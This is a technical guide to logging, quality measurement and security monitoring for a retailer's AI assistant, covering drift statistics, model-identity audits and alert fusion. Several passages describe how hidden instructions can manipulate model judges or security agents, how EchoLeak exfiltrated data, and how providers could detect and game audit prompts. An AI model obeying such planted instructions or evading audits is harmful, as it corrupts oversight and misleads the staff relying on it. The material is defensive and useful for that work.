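The closest equivalent for security events is the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which gives security tools from different companies a common set of field names. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a profile for AI operations, which is a group of extra fields that software can attach to existing types of event. These fields describe the model, its token use and the roles in a conversation.

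According to lmodel's *Class: AiOperationProfile*, an independent rendering of the schema, the profile applies to events about programming interfaces, data stores and running processes, and can include session information. The edit to help-117 would be a data store update event. If that event and the assistant's record both contain the document's identifier and version, an analyst can use either one to find the other, even though their formats differ.

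AWS also reports that the OCSF and OpenTelemetry maintainers have begun working together to join security and operational data. AWS sells services based on OCSF, so its enthusiasm doesn't indicate how soon that work will finish. In the meantime, the shop can keep both formats and put the same identifiers in each.

### Which replies to store and which to grade

Quality staff can work from samples because they want to know an average. If 5% of replies contain errors, a random sample of 1,000 will usually measure that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Security staff can't rely on samples in the same way because they may need to find the one reply that led to a fraudulent refund. Tracing software that keeps a random 1% of requests to save money has a 99% chance of discarding that reply.

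Most deployers can afford to store every record. The assistant's 10,000 weekly records, at 20 kilobytes each, take up 200 megabytes. Grading records costs much more than storing them, because it takes a person's time or another call to a model.

Suppose a bank's assistant sends a million replies a day, and an attack affects 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100 a day. Staff grade 1,000 random replies each day. The chance that they grade at least one affected reply among *n* is

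P = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

After one day, when *n* = 1,000, the chance that staff have graded at least one affected reply is about 9.5%. After 30 days, when *n* = 30,000, it is about 95%. By then the attack has affected around 3,000 replies, and staff have probably graded about three of them.

Those three would be easy to miss, because at an error rate of 5% each daily sample already contains about 50 ordinary errors. To have a 95% chance of grading an affected reply in a single day, staff would need to grade about 30,000 replies. If a model judge costs 1p per reply, grading that many would raise the daily bill from £10 to £300, and grading all million would cost £10,000.

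A more practical approach is to run checks that need little compute on every reply and save the more demanding ones for a sample. The first kind includes checks for passwords in the output, refunds that nobody requested, unusual token counts and documents that someone edited overnight. Bahmad estimates that input filters take microseconds and checks on retrieved text take milliseconds, while the time to scan a reply depends on its length. He argues that for most systems this time is negligible compared with a call to a language model.

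The bank can then grade extra replies from those flagged by a security rule. Suppose a rule flags 2,000 of the day's replies that used documents edited outside working hours, and these include 80 of the 100 affected replies. If staff grade 500 of the 2,000, they can expect to find about 20 affected replies, compared with 0.05 in 500 replies chosen at random from the whole day. The 20 errors would also involve the same few documents, which makes them much harder to dismiss as chance.

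This works only if the rule selects the right replies. It would miss an attack made through an innocent-looking edit at midday, so the bank should also keep grading its random sample.

The bank must also record why it chose each reply for grading. Its 1,000 random replies contain about 50 errors, and its 500 targeted replies contain about 44, of which 20 come from the attack and 24 are ordinary mistakes. If staff combine the two groups, the error rate appears to be 6.3%, although the rate across all replies is still almost exactly 5%. They should calculate the average error rate from the random sample and use the targeted replies only to investigate the signal.

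### Whether to keep the text

Published advice on storing prompts and replies conflicts. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with agencies from the United States and four allied countries, recommends logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. The guidance is mainly for organisations that run another company's model on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat is high. OWASP's *Input threats* also advises logging inputs and outputs so that staff can reconstruct incidents.

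OWASP also publishes the AI Security Verification Standard, a list of testable requirements. A draft of its logging chapter, *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, is more restrictive. It calls for metadata on every interaction, including the user, session, model version, system prompt version, a hash of the input and the decisions of safety filters. By default, the log would contain no text. Software would save full prompts and replies only after detecting a security event, or where user consent and a documented legal basis require it. OWASP has since released version 1.0 with renumbered chapters, so the final wording may differ.

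Saving text only after an alarm protects customers, but it gives quality staff nothing to grade. It also leaves investigators without the text of attacks that security filters miss, which is when they need it most. In the descaling record, both security verdicts were "pass", so the shop would have kept neither the question nor the reply. Staff could still have used the metadata to find the altered article, but only after a customer complained.

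The shop could grade a random sample of replies as it sends them, then save the scores and delete the text. This stores the least personal data, but staff can't grade a reply again if they later find that the judge was unreliable. Alternatively, the shop could store the text separately for a short time. The table gives an example schedule for this second option.

| Data | Who can read it | Kept for |
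|---|---|---|
| Metadata, scores and verdicts | Quality and security staff | 12 months |
| Redacted prompts and replies | Quality staff | 60 days |
| Original text | Two named people, with each access logged | 60 days |
| Records of a suspected attack | The investigators | Until the case closes |
| Old versions of documents and prompts | Quality and security staff | 12 months |

Log retention periods should depend on how long problems take to appear, and 60 days allows for complaints that take six weeks to arrive. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises a draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, under which organisations should keep logs for the long term only where legal or regulatory purposes require it. A third party could receive logs only if it had permission, stored them securely and deleted them when it no longer needed them. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith,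 2026) reports that the draft was close to completion but not final in June 2026.

### Redacting without losing the connection

The draft OWASP chapter calls for software to mask personal data, passwords and confidential business information before it writes the log. The software should replace each address with its own code, used every time that address appears. If it replaces every address with the same word, staff can no longer see that thirty accounts placed orders to one house.

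An ordinary hash is a poor choice for this code. A UK mobile number has only nine digits after the initial 07, so someone with a stolen log could hash all one billion possibilities and look up the matches. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret stored elsewhere, prevents this as long as the secret remains safe.

Hashing whole prompts lets staff count identical messages without reading them, but changing one letter produces an unrelated hash. These counts would therefore miss a distillation campaign that sends thousands of variations on a template. Security checks should run on the original text before redaction, so that masking can't hide an attack from them, and the log should record their results.

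### Protecting the logs from attackers

A log can contain secrets from every part of the system, so an intruder who reads it doesn't need to break into each source. Customers paste card numbers into their messages, engineers put API keys in tool settings, and retrieved documents may be confidential. NSA recommends encrypting logs and keeping the encryption keys in a hardware security module, a device built to protect them. Encryption helps if someone steals a disk, but not if someone takes over the account of an analyst who is allowed to read the log. The shop should therefore also limit what each account can read and search the log regularly for secrets that redaction missed. If staff find a working API key there, they should replace it, since deleting the entry won't help if someone has already copied the key.

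An intruder may also want to change the records, for example by deleting the edit to help-117. NSA recommends backup storage that nobody can alter, and the OWASP draft suggests cryptographic signatures or write-only storage. Another method is to chain the records together. For each record *r*ᵢ, the software calculates

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ),

where *H* is a hash function and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the result for the previous record. Changing one record changes every later result. An intruder who controls the log could recalculate them all, so the shop should send the latest result each hour to a system that the log's administrators can't change. The chain can't reveal a record that was false from the start, for example because the intruder had already altered the software that wrote it.

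Staff still have to add quality scores later and delete customers' text on time. They can add each score as a new record, as OpenTelemetry's evaluation event allows, without changing the original record. If the chain contains only a keyed hash of the text, staff can delete the text itself without breaking the chain.

Finally, the log contains text that attackers wrote, and language models may read it. A customer could end a malicious message with a note telling any grader to mark the reply as correct. A model judge is as open to prompt injection as the assistant, so it might follow the note and give the reply a good quality score.

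The risk is greater when an analyst uses an AI assistant to investigate alerts. AWS describes security agents that automatically retrieve procedures, gather business context and analyse logs. If such an agent could also close alerts or unblock accounts, an instruction hidden in a delivery note might cause it to do so. The shop can limit the damage by giving the judge no tools and accepting only a fixed set of labels from it. The analyst's assistant should have read-only access to records, and a person should approve any decision to close an alert. Staff should also view logged text as plain text, because a viewer that loads links automatically could send data to an outside server, as happened in the EchoLeak attack on Copilot.

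## Measuring quality so that it can also reveal tampering

Good logs help staff trace a bad reply, but first someone has to notice that the replies have got worse. The shop can measure quality in five ways, listed in rough order of cost: reference prompts, statistical tests on inputs and outputs, model judges, human graders, and ground truth that arrives late. Engineers use all five to find ordinary faults, but whether these methods also expose tampering depends on what staff test and what they compare the results with.

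### Reference prompts

Suppose the shop writes 100 reference prompts, five on each of 20 subjects, with answers that software can check, such as "14 days". It sends them through the whole system every day, so that a change to the documents, the system prompt or the model can affect the results.

Reference prompts can give a rare subject as much weight as a popular one. The poisoned subject that only 20 of 10,000 weekly customers asked about would make up 5% of these prompts. If every answer on it were wrong, the overall failure rate would rise from 5% to nearly 10%. The rate would rise this way only if the prompts made the system retrieve the altered article, so staff should write at least one prompt for each document that could do serious harm if someone changed it.

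Some prompts should test security directly. One could ask for a refund that the policy forbids. Another could ask about a test order whose delivery notes contain a harmless instruction, such as including the word "teapot" in the reply. If the assistant starts to obey, it has become easier to manipulate, even if its ordinary answers are still right. The software should check the tool log as well as the reply.

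Running each prompt once may miss intermittent faults. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone noticed. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A prompt sent once during a fault at that rate has an 84% chance of missing it, so staff need a way to add up occasional failures over time.

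### Adding up failures with a cumulative sum

Suppose 5% of reference prompts normally fail, and staff want to know quickly if the rate rises to 10%. They can use a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954. After each prompt, software adds the logarithm of how much more likely that result would be at a 10% failure rate than at 5%:

- A failure adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693.
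- A pass adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054.

If *x*ₜ is the amount for prompt *t*, the score is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ),

and the software raises an alarm when the score reaches 5. The floor at zero prevents a long run of passes from building up credit that would delay a later alarm. About 13 passes cancel out one failure, and eight failures in a row are enough to take the score from zero to an alarm.

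At a failure rate *p*, the score changes by an average of 0.693*p* − 0.054(1 − *p*) per prompt. Dividing 5 by that average gives a rough estimate of the delay.

| Actual failure rate | Average change per prompt | Rough delay before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.017 | False alarms only |
| 10% | +0.021 | 240 prompts |
| 20% | +0.095 | 50 prompts |
| 30% | +0.170 | 30 prompts |

At 100 prompts a day, the shop would detect a 10% failure rate in two or three days and a 30% rate within hours.

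The alarm level has the greatest effect on false alarms. With a level of 5 and a true failure rate of 5%, a false alarm occurs about once in 11,000 prompts, which is every three to four months at 100 prompts a day or about every 11 days at 1,000. Raising the level to 7 makes false alarms about seven times rarer, but increases the delay in detecting a 10% failure rate from 240 prompts to 340.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the baseline, and false alarms become roughly ten times as frequent if the normal failure rate is really 7%. The calculation is valid only if prompts fail independently. A brief outage that makes eight prompts fail together will cause an alarm, as will a badly written check that accepts only "14 days" and rejects "two weeks".

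### Why repeated daily tests cause false alarms

A simpler method is to compare each day's results with the baseline and raise an alarm if the difference is statistically significant. But if each daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 30 independent tests have a 79% chance of at least one. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested a common version of this method, a rolling z-test, on two datasets. Among streams in which nothing had changed, the z-test raised false alarms on 75% in one dataset and 67% in the other.

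Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often staff check the results. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. For the shop, the score could start at 1, double after each failure and be multiplied by 0.947 after each pass. If the failure rate is still 5%, the expected score stays at 1, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1. The chance that the score *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20.

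This is the CUSUM calculation without the logarithm or the floor. Without the floor, 1,000 normal prompts would push the score so low that another 950 prompts or so, at a 10% failure rate, would be needed to trigger an alarm. Practical versions avoid such delays by starting new bets at intervals.

*Who Drifted* also tested the Page–Hinkley method, which is closely related to CUSUM. After calibration it raised few false alarms, but it detected a subtle change in only 8% of streams from one dataset and 40% from the other. The anytime-valid test detected the changes without calibration data, as long as it had enough test items. CUSUM is a reasonable choice for the shop because staff can calculate it in a spreadsheet, but they should check that it can detect the smallest change they care about.

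### Checking that the model is still the same

Checking that answers are correct doesn't establish which model wrote them. A provider might quantise a model (store its weights at lower precision) to save money, a reseller might substitute a cheaper model, or an intruder might alter the weights. Each of these can change the probabilities with which the system chooses its words, even if most answers remain correct, so identity tests check for changes in those probabilities.

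Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test that needs only the text of replies. An auditor sends the same prompts several times to a trusted copy of the model and to the interface under test. If *p* and *p*′ are replies from the trusted copy, and *q* and *q*′ are replies from the interface, the auditor calculates

D = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)],

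where E is an average and *k* counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, replies should match as well between the sets as within them, so D should be close to zero. To find out how large D could be by chance, the auditor can shuffle the two sets together many times and recalculate it.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models, meaning it detected a typical change about three times in four. It detected nearly every swap between different models, but only about three-quarters of swaps within Meta's Llama family. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

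The team then tested 31 commercial interfaces that served Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11, at less than $1 per audit. An interface failed only if it differed from Meta's weights at both full and half precision, so ordinary half-precision serving was not enough to fail. Some interfaces differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would. But a different output distribution isn't always worse, and differences in D were only moderately related to differences in accuracy on a coding task. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose interfaces all passed. The team disclosed this connection and stated that no provider saw the results before publication.

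### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

An audit that costs less than a dollar becomes expensive if the shop runs it every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reduces the test to a one-letter prompt, "x", and a one-token reply. Some interfaces also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The auditor averages each token's log probability over several requests, then compares the averages with those from an earlier date. The values vary slightly between requests, so checking whether they are identical would cause constant false alarms.

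Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. Their method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They then monitored 189 commercial interfaces for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Lambda and Nebius replied to their questions but would not share details, and two other providers did not reply, so most of these changes remain unexplained.

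Only 23% of the interfaces they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* removes that requirement by using border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the likeliest first token. If a small change to the model gives one token's raw score a lead of *δ*, the model chooses it with probability

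1 / (1 + e^(−*δ*/*T*)),

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. For a lead of 0.05, the probability is 51% at a temperature of 1 but 99% at a temperature of 0.01. A change that would be almost invisible at ordinary settings therefore turns an even split into nearly the same answer every time.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose first token varies. Later tests use five of these prompts, again three times each. If nothing has changed and each prompt is equally likely to produce either of two tokens, one prompt has a 25% chance of giving the same token three times, but all five do so only about once in 1,000 tests.

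The table gives the results on collections of deliberately altered models. The last column is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the same measure used for the memory-poisoning detectors. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | What the interface must return | Cost of hourly tests for a year | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Replies of about 50 tokens | $146 | 0.67 |
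| Log-probability tracking | One token, with log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | One token | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The border-input result comes from a later and larger set of altered models, so the figures are not exactly comparable. The developers of the two cheaper methods also ran the comparisons themselves. Even so, the cost difference is large enough that a small company could afford hourly tests.

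The researchers monitored 53 interfaces with border inputs for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirection from a Mistral model to an entirely different one. The method doesn't work everywhere, because the researchers found border inputs for only 73–78% of the 131 interfaces they searched.

### Substitution by resellers

*KBF* (2026) points out that resellers have an incentive to replace an expensive model with a cheap one. Its method identifies models by the limits of their knowledge. Across 16 interfaces, it detected all 155 substitutions and flagged none of the 16 honest controls. With so few controls, however, even a test with a 17% false-alarm rate would have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

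*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave different outputs from the official models on two sets of questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify honest service, since the test covers only the replies the auditor collected.

A reseller could also send most requests to the right model and only some to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore measures how well tests work as the share of substituted replies changes, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate that share. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries an auditor needs:

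*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*).

Here *ε* is the share of requests that go to the wrong model, *q* is the chance that a reply from that model is recognisable, and *δ* is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. If a reseller diverts 10% of requests and 30% of those replies are recognisable, an auditor needs 100 queries for a 95% chance of detecting the substitution. If the reseller diverts 1%, the auditor needs 1,000.

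### What identity tests add to security monitoring

Identity tests check whether a model's behaviour has changed, whatever the reason, so they can detect both cost-cutting and sabotage. They may even help detect a backdoor when staff don't know its trigger, because the fine-tuning that installed it may have slightly changed the model's output probabilities for unrelated prompts. Chauvin and colleagues list backdoors among the changes they hope to catch, although their experiments used ordinary fine-tuning. They also found it harder to detect LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to a model. Comparing a model with its own earlier behaviour can't reveal a backdoor that it already had at the time.

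New graphics processors, a revised system prompt or an intruder could all set off an alarm, so the alarm alone doesn't identify the cause. Some changes are also easier to detect than others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* found that its test did not react to small changes in temperature, and that whether it detected lower precision depended on the model and the prompt. Every hour, the shop can run an identity test that takes little compute. After an alarm, it can run the full set of reference prompts to see whether the change has affected answers that matter to customers.

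### Keeping test prompts private

A provider that recognises a test could send it to the original model and answer other requests with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this as one way a dishonest provider could defeat an audit. An intruder who found the shop's list of reference prompts could similarly leave the answers to those prompts correct and change others.

The shop should keep its prompts outside the system they test, limit who can read them and regularly replace some of them. It can turn real customer questions into new prompts after removing personal details. Published prompts are still useful for comparing providers, but good results on them are weaker evidence if the model fails private prompts on the same subjects.

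A provider may also block a test without intending to hide anything. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues noticed that OpenAI had begun to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter. This stopped the one-token test on OpenRouter, but the test still worked on OpenAI's own interface. Staff should treat a test that stops returning results as a gap in monitoring, not a pass.

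### Comparing distributions

Reference prompts cover only the questions that staff thought of. Distribution tests use real traffic and don't require correct answers.

One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether new borrowers resemble those in the data behind a credit model. If *e* is a category's share in the baseline and *a* is its share now,

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) · ln(*a*/*e*).

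Suppose questions about delivery, returns and repairs move from 50%, 30% and 20% of the total to 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Topic | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 × ln(0.80) = 0.022 |
| Returns | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Repairs | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 × ln(1.50) = 0.041 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.063 |

The total is below 0.1, the usual level for a first warning, even though questions about repairs have risen by half. These levels are only conventions. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives 0.25 as the usual threshold for a substantial change, while *Metric Hub* (2026) gives 0.2.

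Fixed levels also ignore sample size. *A critical review* notes that a rescaled version of the index approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, which allows a significance test. To rescale the index, staff divide it by 1/*n* + 1/*m*, where *n* is the number of current questions and *m* the number of baseline questions. With three topics, a result above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. If the shop has 10,000 questions in each period, an index of 0.063 becomes 314, which is very unlikely to occur by chance. With 100 questions in each, it becomes 3.1, which is not significant. At that size, an index above 0.1 would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

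The index is particularly bad at detecting changes in rare but costly events. If the share of conversations that end in a refund rises from 1% to 2%, the index is only 0.007. But in a week with 10,000 conversations, that is 100 extra refunds, which could cost up to £5,000. Staff should count such events separately. The index also becomes infinite when a category is missing from one period, as air fryers were before the shop sold them, so staff need to combine very rare categories or start a new baseline.

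Staff should also compare current traffic with both last week's traffic and an older, approved baseline. If the ten-point change in topics were spread over ten weeks, the first weekly comparison would give an index of only about 0.0007. A baseline that staff update every week can hide an attacker's slow changes to outputs in the same way.

### Whether drift tests notice attacks

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested whether drift detectors notice deliberately misleading inputs as well as natural changes. They used two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects such as animals and vehicles. They rotated images, added noise, removed examples of one category or made tiny changes that cause a classifier to make mistakes. Each kind of change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images.

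The best method passed the images through an existing classifier and compared the probabilities it assigned to each category before and after the change. For each category, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Because the method ran several tests at once, it required stronger evidence from each.

This method detected the misleading inputs in 43% of trials with 100 images, 83% with 1,000 and 90% with 10,000. These averages include trials in which every image was misleading, which is unlikely in practice. When only 10% of images had changed, the method detected the various kinds of change in 54% of trials with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. Three altered photos of a glass jug from one customer would be far harder to detect.

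Rabanser and colleagues said they were not offering a defence against worst-case attacks. Their methods compress each image into a few numbers, and an attacker could in principle alter the images without changing those numbers. The tests also reacted to harmless differences, flagging the standard split of the digit images into training and test sets, partly because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right.

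The study left monitoring continuous data streams and language for later work. *WATCH* (2025) has since adapted anytime-valid tests to deployed AI systems, and *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) takes a similar approach to unstructured data. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes tests that look only for shifts that reduce performance, so harmless shifts don't trigger expensive interventions.

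Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, show that many commonly used detectors miss some kinds of drift completely, and that combining different detectors can reduce this problem. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, reviewed 94 studies and found that many shifts do no harm and some failures cause no detectable shift. In their example, younger users suddenly seem to visit a website less often. The cause could be a marketing campaign for older shoppers, a competitor's sale or a broken data feed, and the drift test gives the same alert for each.

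### Model judges

Distribution tests can't show whether a new kind of reply is wrong. A model judge can grade it, but the judge's own errors affect the result. Suppose 5% of the assistant's replies are wrong, and the judge fails 80% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. It will fail

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 7.8%

of all replies, and nearly half of those failures will be mistakes. If staff know both of the judge's rates, they can estimate the true error rate:

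(0.078 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 5%.

Now suppose the provider updates the judge, and the new version fails 8% of correct replies. The measured failure rate rises to 11.6%, although the assistant hasn't changed. A CUSUM chart based on the judge's grades would soon raise an alarm, and staff could waste days looking for a fault or an intruder in the wrong system. A more lenient judge could instead hide a real attack.

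*Who Drifted* separates these possibilities with anchor items, which are fixed examples that the judge grades repeatedly. The shop could save 50 right and 50 wrong replies that people have carefully checked, and have the judge grade them along with each day's new replies. If the grades for the saved replies change, the judge has changed. If they stay the same while grades for new replies fall, the assistant or its traffic is more likely the cause. Anchors are less helpful if the new replies contain a kind of error that is missing from the saved ones.

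A reply can also influence the judge, for example through a hidden instruction to mark the answer as correct. To test for this, staff can add such instructions to some of the wrong anchor replies and check that the judge still fails them. They can also remove any text addressed to a grader from a suspicious reply and have the judge grade it again. If the two grades differ, a person should read the reply.

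Using a judge from a different provider than the assistant's model is safer, because one faulty update could otherwise worsen the replies and make the judge more likely to accept them. The two models can still make the same mistake, since both may rely on the same false statement in a retrieved document.

### Human grading

A person with the right manual can often catch errors that a judge accepts. But at four minutes per reply, grading 400 replies takes almost 27 hours. The shop can use most of the person's grading time to check the judge and to grade replies that other tests have flagged.

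*Failing Loudly* suggests one way to choose which cases to check. A classifier is trained to distinguish baseline data from recent data, and people then label the examples it most confidently identifies as recent. If the model does badly on them, the shift is probably harmful. In the experiments, this required only one label for every 100 to 1,000 examples. If the shop applied the method to its replies, the advice to use undiluted descaler might rank near the top because that wording was new. However, the evidence comes from images, so the shop would need to test the method on its own conversations.

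Staff also need to check that graders agree for the right reasons. Suppose two people each pass 95% of replies. Even if they passed replies at random, they would agree on

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of them. If they actually agree on 92%, that is only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement as a share of the maximum possible, (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16. A value that low means the instructions are unclear or the task requires expertise that the graders don't have.

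Graders shouldn't know whether a reply was sampled at random or flagged by a security rule, because people who expect an attack may judge ordinary mistakes more harshly. The grading form should offer more than "right" and "wrong", so that graders can report anything odd in a correct answer, such as an unnecessary link or a brand the customer never mentioned.

### Ground truth that arrives late

The best evidence of whether a prediction was correct may come weeks later, such as when a technician repairs a dishwasher or a customer returns a jug. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial system that uses shared identifiers to match such results to earlier predictions, then calculates accuracy in hourly batches.

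Staff should group results by the date of the reply, not the date on which they learned whether it was correct, and give every group the same amount of time for results to arrive. Otherwise, last week's replies will look better than replies from two months ago because they have had only a few days to cause complaints. The shop could count only the complaints that arrive within 14 days of each reply. If a typical week's 10,000 replies lead to 30 such complaints, the weekly count will usually vary by chance between about 19 and 41, so a week with 48 deserves investigation.

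Late results are rarely a random sample. Customers whose machines work have no reason to call a technician, so the repair records overrepresent the model's wrong answers. A rival could also submit false complaints. The shop can correct some of this bias by asking a small random group of customers whether the advice worked.

Late ground truth can also expose tampering that earlier measurements missed. Staff should look for replies that the judge passed but later evidence contradicted, then check whether they have anything in common. If they are spread evenly across subjects and documents, the judge may be too lenient. If most relied on one recently edited article, staff have good reason to send its edit history to a security analyst. They should also add the question that drew the false answer to the reference prompts, so that the same answer would fail within a day if it returned.

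## Combining quality and security alarms

When a quality alarm and a security alarm point to the same document or account, staff have good reason to check it first. The strength of that reason depends on how rare attacks are and how often the two detectors make the same mistakes.

### Why most alarms are false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) first set out this problem for computer intrusions. Its example is a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers produce a million log records a day. If two intrusions a day affected ten records each, only 2 records in 100,000 would come from an intruder. If a detector caught all of those records but also raised a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. To make two-thirds of them real, it would have to cut false alarms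 to 1 in 100,000 harmless records.

Axelsson acknowledged that his numbers were assumptions, but his argument holds wherever attacks are much rarer than ordinary activity. He also expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even with enough time to investigate each one.

Suppose the shop has grown into a national chain, and its assistant now handles 100,000 account-hours a day (an account-hour is one account's activity during one hour). Ten of them contain an attack. A security detector catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless account-hours. A quality detector catches 60% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless account-hours. The table shows a typical day if the detectors' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

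| Staff examine | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every security alarm | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Every quality alarm | 6 | About 2,000 | 0.3% |
| Alarms from either detector | 9.6 | About 2,980 | 0.3% |
| Only alarms from both detectors | 5.4 | About 20 | 21% |

Examining every alarm from either detector catches almost every attack, but it produces 3,000 alarms a day, more than anyone can read. Gu, Cárdenas and Lee (2008) warned in *Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems* that this rule overwhelms the analyst. Requiring an alarm from both detectors cuts the list to about 25 a day, but only 5.4 of those are real (10 × 0.9 × 0.6), so nearly half the attacks are missed.

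### When both detectors make the same mistake

The 20 false alarms in the last row come from multiplying the two error rates (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.02). If the detectors tend to fail together, the true number can be far higher. For example, if 30% of the false security alarms also trip the quality detector, staff receive 300 false alarms alongside the same 5.4 real ones, so under 2% of the alarms raised by both detectors are real.

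One new group of customers could have this effect. Suppose the chain opens a Polish-language site, and 2,000 of the day's account-hours come from people writing in Polish. The security detector wrongly flags 30% of these account-hours because it learned mostly from English messages. The quality detector wrongly flags 50% because the questions don't match its baseline. Even if the errors are independent within this group, both detectors flag 2,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 300 harmless account-hours. Suppose the other 98,000 account-hours produce 400 false security alarms and 1,000 false quality alarms. If these are also independent, they coincide about four times.

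If staff separate the Polish conversations from the rest, agreement between the detectors becomes useful again. In the remaining traffic, both flag the same five or so real attacks and four harmless account-hours. If staff muted the Polish alarms, an attacker could avoid them by writing in Polish, so staff should build a separate baseline for those customers. Until it is ready, a Polish speaker should read a sample of the flagged conversations.

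A product launch can set off both detectors, as the holiday sale did. It helps to show a calendar of launches, advertising campaigns and software releases beside each alarm. Leest and colleagues found that engineers often record such knowledge only in chat messages or personal notes, where the person on call may never see it.

Staff can also check which accounts are behaving differently. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) describes drift that attackers cause by changing their inputs to get past a particular model. Only the malicious inputs change, whereas a launch usually affects many kinds of customer. A shift confined to a few related accounts is therefore more suspicious than one across the whole site. An attacker with thousands of accounts could still make a shift look widespread.

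The chain can test whether the detectors share mistakes without knowing which alarms are real. Attacks are so rare that nearly all joint alarms are false unless the detectors are extremely precise. If the detectors were independent, staff would expect about 25 joint alarms a day. If staff count 300, the detectors share a cause of error, and reading a few dozen of those alarms will probably reveal it. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that false positives deserve the same careful analysis as real detections.

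Overlap among the real attacks matters much less here. If one detector catches 9 of 10 attacks and the other catches 6, the number caught by both must be 5 or 6.

### Linking alarms that share a detail

The simplest way to combine alarms is to group those that share an account, document, model version or time window into one case. Staff can do this with identifiers already in the logs, without knowing either detector's error rate.

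| Shared detail | Quality alarm | Security alarm | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The assistant promises a refund that the policy forbids | The customer has told it dozens of times to ignore the policy | An angry customer who keeps rephrasing a complaint |
| Document | Answers about descaling fail | Someone edited the article at 02:14 | An author working late |
| Model version | Reference prompts start to fail | The version matches no announced release | The provider forgot to announce an update |
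| Time window | Replies on many subjects get worse one afternoon | An administrator logs in from a new device that afternoon | An engineer repairing a fault while travelling |

A shared detail is stronger evidence when it is rare. Suppose the chain has 20 quality alarms and 10 security alarms about documents in one day. If staff link every quality alarm to every security alarm from that day, they get 200 links. If they link only alarms about the same document, and each alarm points at random to one of 400 documents, they will get an average of 0.5 links by chance. Chance links will be more common in practice because the assistant retrieves some documents far more often than others. It uses the returns policy for a large share of questions, so many unrelated alarms will involve that policy, and a link through it is weaker evidence than a link through an article that customers rarely need.

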